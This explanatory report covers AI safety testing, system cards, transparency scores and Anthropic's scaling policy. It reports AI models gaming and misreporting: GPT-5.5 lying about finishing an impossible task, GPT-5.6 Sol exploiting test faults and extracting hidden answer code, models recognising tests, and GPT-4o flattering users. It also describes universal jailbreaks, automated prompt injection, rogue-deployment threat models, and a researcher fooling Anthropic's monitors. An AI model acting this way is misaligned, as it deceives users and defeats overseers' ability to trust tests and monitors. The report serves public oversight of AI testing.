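Evaluators now get better access to models, even though testing periods are short. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its biological content filters switched off. AISI and CAISI each received a version close to the one OpenAI would launch and another that refused less often. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of summer 2026, METR got the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding tool and answered questions about risk inside the company. An evaluator can probably learn more about a model's abilities in a week with this access than in a month with a product that keeps refusing requests.

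Outside testers with better access still need time to check fixes. Before GPT-5.5's launch, AISI's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak, a single method that got harmful answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. But the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify the final safeguards, and OpenAI launched the model anyway. OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak from its separate campaigns with outside red-teamers. This is useful evidence, but weaker than a new attempt by AISI's experts would have been.

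In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He acknowledged that the repaired safeguards might be robust, and that monitoring and account bans added protection. His main objection was that no developer has to wait for an evaluator's approval or act on its findings. OpenAI did not deny AISI access, and the configuration problem may have been an honest mistake. But a company that needed AISI's approval would have had to fix the problem and let AISI try again.

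### Automated red-teaming

OpenAI's main defence in 2025 was automation, which it has since greatly expanded. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Each GPU hour is an hour's work by the equivalent of one Nvidia A100 chip, so the total equals a thousand such chips running for 29 days. OpenAI also trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which AI models improve by competing with each other. GPT-Red is best at prompt injection, planting instructions in material that another model will read, such as the output of a software tool.

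Another method, deployment simulation, estimates how a model will behave in ordinary use. OpenAI took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used automatic graders to count the bad replies. It predicted, for example, that about 8.6 replies per 100,000 would violate its harassment policy. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 the same way and compared the results with real use, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

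Automated testing covers more cases than human testers ever could, so OpenAI had a point when it said that days of testing now achieve more than they once did. But GPU hours measure effort, not results, and nobody has shown how many of them equal a week of expert work. Simulations based on old conversations are also poorly suited to finding new kinds of misuse, because they start from what people did with the previous model. OpenAI runs and reports these tests itself, and automation speeds up its testing without giving outsiders more time to check it.

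Even a much longer test would miss some dangers. Anthropic notes in its card for Opus 4.5 that a model answers far fewer queries in testing than it will after release. If it inserted a security flaw into code only very rarely, testers would probably never see it, but some user would eventually encounter it. OpenAI continues automated red-teaming after launch, and with Astra it began monitoring all external use in which the model operates tools. This lets the company catch some failures that earlier tests missed, but only after customers have been exposed to them.

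### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a good test doesn't protect users if the company overrides its result. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company released a sycophantic model. The automated tests had looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, however, had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed sycophancy for a while, but the company had no specific test for it before launches. OpenAI gave the good usage figures more weight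 than the testers' vague unease and released the model.

Those figures were particularly unlikely to reveal this fault. OpenAI had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests also use such ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well on them. The testers' impressions were less precise but did not have that bias. OpenAI's biggest mistake, according to Willison (2025), appeared to be trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers' impressions.

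OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as possible reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgement. Previously, its safety tests could block a launch mainly over harm by malicious users, and it used tests for deception and false statements mostly to track progress. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

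This change made testing stronger on paper, and OpenAI has carried out at least some of it. In 2025 the company admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch process. By 2026 it was testing GPT-5.6 in long simulated conversations about emotional reliance and mental health. It is harder to find out whether testers' doubts have since outweighed good usage figures in a launch decision, because companies seldom leave a public record when they quietly cancel a launch.

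### Models that recognise or cheat tests

Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model's output often mentioned that it might be in a test. Good behaviour in those conditions is weak evidence of good behaviour outside tests. Apollo thought that learning much more would require substantial new experiments and a long time, so it declined to give any formal assessment. Anthropic published that explanation, including Apollo's warning that its work was not evidence for or against the model's alignment, and released the model on 5 February.

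AISI found a similar problem by a different method. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute has a model act as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company and checks whether it sabotages safety research. The institute also studies whether the model can distinguish such simulations from real use. According to Anthropic's summary of the results, Opus 4.6 was good at this but did not always mention its suspicions. Counting how often a model says it is in a test will therefore miss some cases where it has noticed.

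A test result can still be useful when the model suspects it is being tested. Apollo assessed GPT-5.5 even though the model voiced moderate or stronger suspicion in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 also lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, so its suspicion did not prevent all bad behaviour.

Anthropic has tried to measure how awareness of testing affects a model's behavior by suppressing the internal signals it associates with that awareness. In Opus 4.5, this made misconduct slightly more common in a blackmail scenario but changed nothing in two others. Anthropic concluded from related tests that the effect on deception and sycophancy was probably not severe. An outside evaluator would need access to the model's internals to repeat the experiment.

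Cheating can also ruin a measurement. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

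METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that Sol did not reach OpenAI's highest risk level for AI self-improvement, based on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. METR had deeper access than in most earlier tests, but the model's cheating made METR more dependent on OpenAI, the company it was checking.

### What keeps the tests short

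The pace of releases is the best-supported explanation for the short tests. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI was rushing to keep up with competitors, and the similar testing periods at Anthropic suggest that it faced similar pressure. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 that summer and GPT-6 Astra in September. On that schedule, six months of testing would delay a model until after its successor was ready.

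Automation may explain how OpenAI could finish its own tests sooner, and it also saves outside evaluators time when they reuse automated tests. It doesn't explain why outside evaluators would have only days for a test that required new work, as Apollo's did.

Evaluators' limits also matter, but they seem to affect how thoroughly a model is tested more than how long testing lasts. AISI capped GPT-5.5 at 50 million tokens per attempt on its smaller cyber tasks and 100 million on its simulated networks, and the model's performance was still improving at those limits. With higher token limits, AISI might have found greater abilities in the same number of days. A shortage of staff could also make a long access period useless, but METR's complaint about o3 was that it had too little time. Models that recognise or cheat tests have made the shortage of time worse, since evaluators now need longer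 to work out what a result means.

### Testing companies on a schedule

One way to avoid the launch deadline is to test models separately from any launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that such agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down.

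Assessing a whole company covers models that the public may never see, along with the monitoring around them. One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR considers regular assessments of whole companies much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than tests of one model at its public launch. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

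The four companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. But each company could redact its private information, and could leave the project without any public notice until it had approved the use of that information. Readers therefore could not have known if a fifth company had taken part and withdrawn. METR also admitted that it needs good relations with the companies and that this influenced some of its decisions. It avoided comparing them, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, but it stood by its conclusions.

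The improvement did not carry over to METR's next major pre-launch test, its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR understood that the teams were checking only for confidential information, and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

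## Model cards and system cards

A company has even more control over the documents it writes about its own models than OpenAI had over METR's post, and for most readers these documents are the main account of how the company tested its models. The system card grew out of the model card, a short form for describing a model and its limits, which researchers designed for much simpler software. Companies now use the two names loosely.

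### The original nine sections

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) worried that developers were releasing systems such as face recognition with little information about whom they failed. The people affected were often the first to find out. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial software could not detect her face, and later helped to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The paper, presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a card of one or two pages, and included a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

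| Section | What the developer should report | In the smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, which version and what type | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, first version |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, and uses to avoid | Adding cartoon smiles to photos, but not judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect results | Age and gender, with skin type relevant but missing from the data |
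| Metrics | How the developer measures performance, and why that way | Four kinds of error rate |
| Evaluation data | The test data and the reason for choosing it | Part of a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same for training data, where possible | Another part of the same set |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
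| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests needed | The gender labels allow only two values |

The seventh section mattered most to the original purpose, because an overall error rate can hide a failure that affects one group. When the smile detector reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted a new card for every new version. Their second sample card covered a filter for toxic comments. The filter's first version had performed poorly on words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth version did better.

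Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged most of the proposal's limits. They allowed developers to keep training data confidential, and the toxicity filter's card listed its data as proprietary. They warned that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They therefore also wanted outside audits and adversarial testing.

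### From two pages to a safety report

The model card suited a program with one job, but a general-purpose model has no short list of intended uses, and much of the danger lies in what a determined user could get it to do. The product around the model matters too. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 paper on system cards, which explain how a complex system works as a whole. The White House pledges of July 2023 then added newer concerns to the old ones. Under the pledge quoted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), a report should cover dangerous capabilities and adversarial tests as well as fairness, bias and the model's limitations.

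OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is a good example of the modern document. The model writes software and can work on long tasks by itself. After a short set of tests for forbidden content, OpenAI explains how it confines the model to an isolated workspace, with network access off by default, and how it trained the model not to destroy a user's work. A long section on severe risks then gives results from biology and cybersecurity tests and the risk level OpenAI assigned to each subject. The caveats retain some of the 2019 form. OpenAI lists what each of its three cybersecurity tests fails to measure, and concedes that even good scores on all three would not prove a model had reached its "High" level.

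A longer card does not always let readers check the conclusions. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025 with a checklist called STREAM, which McCaslin had helped to write. At least one report satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria fully or in part, but none met the other seven. No company gave a sample question from its tests, for instance, or stated in concrete terms what result would have changed its conclusion. The companies could not have followed the checklist at the time, because it came out later, but several omissions affected what a reader would conclude:

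- Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test the experts had faced a harder version, which flatters the model.)
- OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. On a harder version, which the test's makers later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.
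- Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but gave no example. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or only recall.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

In early 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that carries out long web searches and writes reports, and published its system card weeks later. In late March Google opened its best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the public as a "preview", also without a card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming", but a week later Nolan and Kahn reported that there was still none. A six-page card appeared about three weeks after the launch. The fuller report that Reed and colleagues examined came out on 27 June.

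Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said that it publishes a complete safety report once per model family, when the final version becomes fully available (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Under this policy, whether a complete report was due depended on whether Google still called the model a "preview". Google limited what preview users could do, but it was also making the model widely available to American college students. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, thought that Google had either not finished its safety tests or had decided to hold back the results until general release. Google's statement of 2 April supports the second possibility, though outsiders had no way to confirm it.

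In August 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. The requests were sensible because the pledges set no deadline in days, so Google could argue that a late report still honoured them. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that the UK AI Security Institute had been among Gemini 2.5's testers. In April it had not answered a direct question about the institute's role, so public pressure seems to have produced at least one disclosure.

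In April 2025, OpenAI published no report on GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks, and the White House pledges covered only models more powerful than anything already available, so the wording of the pledges gave OpenAI a fair argument. But Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, a model in which its own tests had found some risk, though not enough to prevent release. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 was more dangerous. If a company counts only its best model as "frontier", it can release a model that is riskier than its predecessor without publishing a report on it.

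xAI gave no reason at all. By 17 July it had released Grok 4 without a safety report and had not answered Fortune's questions about whether one existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI had not made the White House pledges but had signed the Seoul commitments, which call for openness about risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". He noted that users were already finding behaviour that xAI had not documented, such as the model looking up Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

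News stories written soon after a launch can prove that a card was late, but not that it was never published. The companies' explanations also differ in quality. Google and OpenAI each gave a rule that outsiders could apply to the next release, even if the rule was convenient for the company.

### Cards under California's SB 53

Before SB 53, a company that failed to publish a report might have broken a pledge, but now it may also be breaking the law. OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.3-Codex with the model on 5 February 2026. The Midas Project's complaint was about whether the model needed the framework's protections against a model that deceives its overseers or sabotages safety research, rather than about a missing card.

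OpenAI wrote in the card that it needs these protections only when "High" cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI used indirect tests and its own experts' opinions to conclude that the model lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project objected that a less advanced OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the supposedly ambiguous wording did not look ambiguous to him.

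The card supports only part of the allegation. In it, OpenAI confirms that it treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity as a precaution, its first launch at that level. OpenAI also describes the model as having "proficiency in autonomous operations" and making coherent progress over long tasks. These statements seem to conflict with a finding that the model lacks long-range autonomy, although the framework may use that term for something more demanding. They don't establish that OpenAI broke its own rules. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

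The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. This objection is probably more important for the future of cards, because a framework does little to constrain a release if the company can settle the framework's meaning in the same document that announces the release. SB 53 requires a public justification for material changes, but a company can describe a change as a clarification.

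A month later, on 5 March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several risky kinds of work, including biological research, and said they had found no public safety tests of it. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, Pro scored 83%, compared with 77% for Google's best model and 69% for Anthropic's.

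Mahajan and his co-author later corrected the post in two ways. First, OpenAI had already been releasing Pro versions without separate cards since at least o3-pro in 2025. Second, Pro was probably the same model with extra computing power, perhaps producing several answers and choosing the best. If so, SB 53, which requires a report on each new model, may not require a second report for Pro. They did not claim that OpenAI had violated the law, and they thought a catastrophe from Pro highly unlikely.

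OpenAI has recognised that extra computing power can change a risk assessment. It ran its biology tests on GPT-5 Pro as well as the ordinary version of GPT-5, because the ordinary version was close to the "High" threshold. It may have concluded that GPT-5.4 Pro needed no such check, or it may have run one privately. OpenAI ought to disclose which in the system card, because customers buy the whole system.

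Developers also do more of their reporting in private now, for example to the EU's AI Office. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. This may give officials more information while leaving customers and outside researchers with less.

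### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose about themselves and their main models, in cards and elsewhere. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 items, worth one point each, from training data to protection for whistleblowers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The December 2025 edition is the latest listed on the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

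| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer (AI for businesses) | – | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral (France) | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Number of companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |

The averages exaggerate the fall. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 items as the 2023 index. The 2025 index kept only nine unchanged, added 55 new ones and altered the rest, often making them stricter. It also scored xAI, the image company Midjourney, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, and all four did badly. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and about 49 in 2025. Changes in the list of companies therefore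 account for roughly two-thirds of the 17-point drop, and the stricter items probably explain some of the rest.

The Index's sources also changed. In 2023 the researchers collected what was already public. In 2024 the companies prepared reports for them, disclosing new information on almost 17 items on average. Stanford CRFM reports that the share of companies agreeing to prepare reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers prepared the other reports themselves, including Anthropic's and Mistral's, and these scored about half as much on average as the reports companies prepared. A low score can therefore mean that a company did less paperwork for the Index, although declining to answer also makes a company less open. Microsoft declined and has no score for 2025.

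Comparing what one company disclosed in different years gives better evidence than the averages do. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named nobody in 2025. OpenAI explained in GPT-4's system card how reviewers and automatic systems catch people who break its rules, but gave much less detail in o3's card. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

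Several of the original nine sections have nearly vanished at some companies. Google, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and design. Companies earned an average of 15% of the points for the properties of their training data. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power the final training run had used, so outsiders often can't confirm whether a model is above SB 53's computing threshold.

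Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model was released: Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs. A high total on the Index does not prove that a company's models are safe, because the Index also gives points for disclosing a model's energy use or cost. IBM's 95 means that it was unusually open about how it built and sells its models.

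### Bias, energy and labour

Reuel and colleagues looked more closely at the concerns behind the original card. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models between 2018 and 2025, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each for the detail it gave on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no mention, and 3 meant enough detail for a reader to understand the result.

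Across all seven subjects, developers' reports scored far lower than outside evaluations, at 0.77 against 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the method. The researchers found outside studies by searching for these subjects, so a paper on bias was bound to discuss bias, while a company's report had to cover everything. The trend within developers' reports is more informative. Weighting the study's quarterly figures by the number of models gives these averages:

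| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Environmental cost | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The mix of developers changed over these years, which may explain some of the decline. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, including Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest. Google's and Anthropic's reports showed similar declines. The average for bias reporting rose from 0.3 to 1.1 between the second and third quarters of 2025, so the decline was not steady. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the people who label data and moderate content.

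In September 2025 the researchers interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One company employee said of bias that "it's not a priority right now", and that the political climate led the company to downplay it. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing about it. Sensitive content got more attention, because interviewees found it easier to measure and because business customers fear embarrassment. The first employee said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, if they affect business figures, or "if regulation forces us".

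Ten anonymous interviews can't represent a whole industry, but these were unusually candid. They also suggest that some of the gaps have innocent causes, since interviewees complained of too few staff and a lack of good methods for measuring bias or harm to workers. These problems explain the gaps in energy reporting less well, because developers had reported energy use in some detail only a few years earlier. The study did not judge the quality of the tests, and it left out areas such as biological weapons, where the cards' coverage has grown.

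### Why the card survived but lost some of its content

Companies still publish cards, despite the lapses of 2025, but their reporting on bias and energy has weakened. One reason is that a missing card is easy to see. Journalists noticed within days or weeks that the cards for Gemini and Grok were missing. A missing section attracts much less attention, and it took a large research team to show that environmental reporting had declined. A company can therefore avoid most of the criticism by publishing a card, even if it leaves out the sections it chooses.

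Rivalry explains reasonably well why cards come out late. In 2025, Bankston and Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, both blamed the rush to market, though neither had inside knowledge. Rivalry also explains why companies say little about how they build their models. Google told Wan and colleagues that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods. But rivalry encourages some disclosure, because good test scores advertise a model. That may be why companies publish far more about capabilities than about risks.

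Fear of lawsuits is a plausible reason for secrecy about training data. Copyright holders have sued several developers, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues also suggest that reporting a risk could expose a company to legal claims from people the model later harms. The evidence is mostly circumstantial, since companies prefer to cite trade secrets. Fear of copyright lawsuits also can't explain why developers stopped reporting energy use.

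Customers seem to influence disclosure more than critics do. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the top three companies in the 2025 Index, all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. IBM uses its openness in its marketing. Consumers choosing a chatbot have little use for a table of error rates by age and gender. Amazon also sells its models to businesses but scored only 39, so demand from businesses doesn't guarantee disclosure.

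Reporting on bias had already fallen by 2024, before the Trump administration took office, and the largest drop in environmental reporting came between 2022 and 2023. The change in American politics therefore can't have started the decline, though it may have made bias a less welcome subject, as the interviewee said.

These changes came before the laws, so the laws did not cause them, but they may make them last. SB 53 requires companies to report on catastrophic risks, the part of the card they had already expanded, and gives them no comparable reason to restore the sections on bias or energy. The EU's AI Act could bring back one of the original fields, training data, because it requires developers to publish a summary of that data. Wan and colleagues expected this requirement to raise scores from 2026 onwards.

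## Promises to pause if safeguards fall short

SB 53 makes large developers report on catastrophic risks but lets them decide, in their own safety frameworks, how much risk is too much. The boldest rule in these frameworks was the pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Keeping that promise could hurt a company far more than running a test or writing a report, because its rivals keep working while it waits. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

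### How an if-then promise works

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 has an if-then form: if a model becomes capable of something dangerous, then the company must have certain safeguards before it goes further. Anthropic (2023) grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its best model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. For biological weapons, the step up to ASL-3 worked like this:

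1. Threshold: a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. Test: Anthropic would check for warning signs during training, using evaluations that it was developing with biosecurity experts. The tests had to leave a margin, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, between the warning and the danger.
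3. Required safeguards: Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and even a state could do so only at significant expense. Before deployment it also needed automatic detection of misuse, and expert red-teamers had to find no risk of catastrophe.
4. Consequence: if the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training, delay deployment, or both.

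A pause therefore depends on the first three steps. If the threshold is vague or the test is weak, the company never has to pause. Anthropic also ran the tests, interpreted the results and could rewrite the policy.

In a footnote to the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for judging a model's danger, so that it could not defend a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous rival. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The policy had one narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency" in which a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

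### Looser rules and stronger safeguards, 2024–2025

Anthropic made the policy more flexible in October 2024. Version 2.0 replaced fixed tests with a duty to argue that a model was still far from each threshold. On its policy page, Anthropic admitted four small lapses during the first year. These included finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal. Anthropic then relaxed two of the rules it had failed to meet, extending the testing interval from three months to six and replacing the sixfold margin with informal estimates. It said the short interval had led to rushed work, which is believable given how little time testers usually get.

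Version 2.0 also contained a much broader competitor clause, a term that lets a company relax or drop a safeguard if rivals do not apply it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, but would then have to lobby the US government to act. An ordinary competitor could trigger this clause, while the 2023 exception applied only to an actor close to a rogue state or a madman.

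In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another promise from the first version, which was to define tests for ASL-4 before training a model that needed ASL-3. The company called the old approach needlessly complex. The change was conveniently timed, since Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards that May. But the March version also added a threshold beyond ASL-3 for weapons programmes run by moderately resourced states, so Anthropic was still planning for more dangerous models.

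Anthropic's activation of safeguards in May 2025 is the best evidence that an if-then promise can work. Anthropic was not sure its models had crossed the bioweapons threshold, but it could no longer make a strong case that they had not, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. They included classifiers that screen both users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic (2026) says it developed these classifiers to comply with the policy.

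In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that it was about to apply. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. From 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the bioweapons danger came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument is reasonable for the most likely route, but weaker for an insider who publishes the weights, since a single theft would then give everyone an unguarded copy. Because Anthropic made the change while activating the standard, it also can't easily show that it was following the evidence rather than its deadline.

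### What replaced the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

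Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July, still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
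| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here refers only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Under the current policy, a model that crossed the bioweapons threshold would not by itself trigger a delay. Anthropic instead promises to keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 protections, and Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to do so.

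The table also has no row for probably the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic would not have a significant lead, and its competitors would not all be safe. In such cases Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the decision entirely to its judgement.

Anthropic added three practices to make up for the lost promise. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment and safeguards. Anthropic grades itself against these goals but says they are not hard commitments. It has said it will try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it can't reach it.

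Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must explain in each report why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report if its case relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger rivals already create. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its assessment of misaligned AI as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and lists reasons the assessment could be wrong.

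Anthropic requires external review of a report only if it covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must be free to publish criticism.

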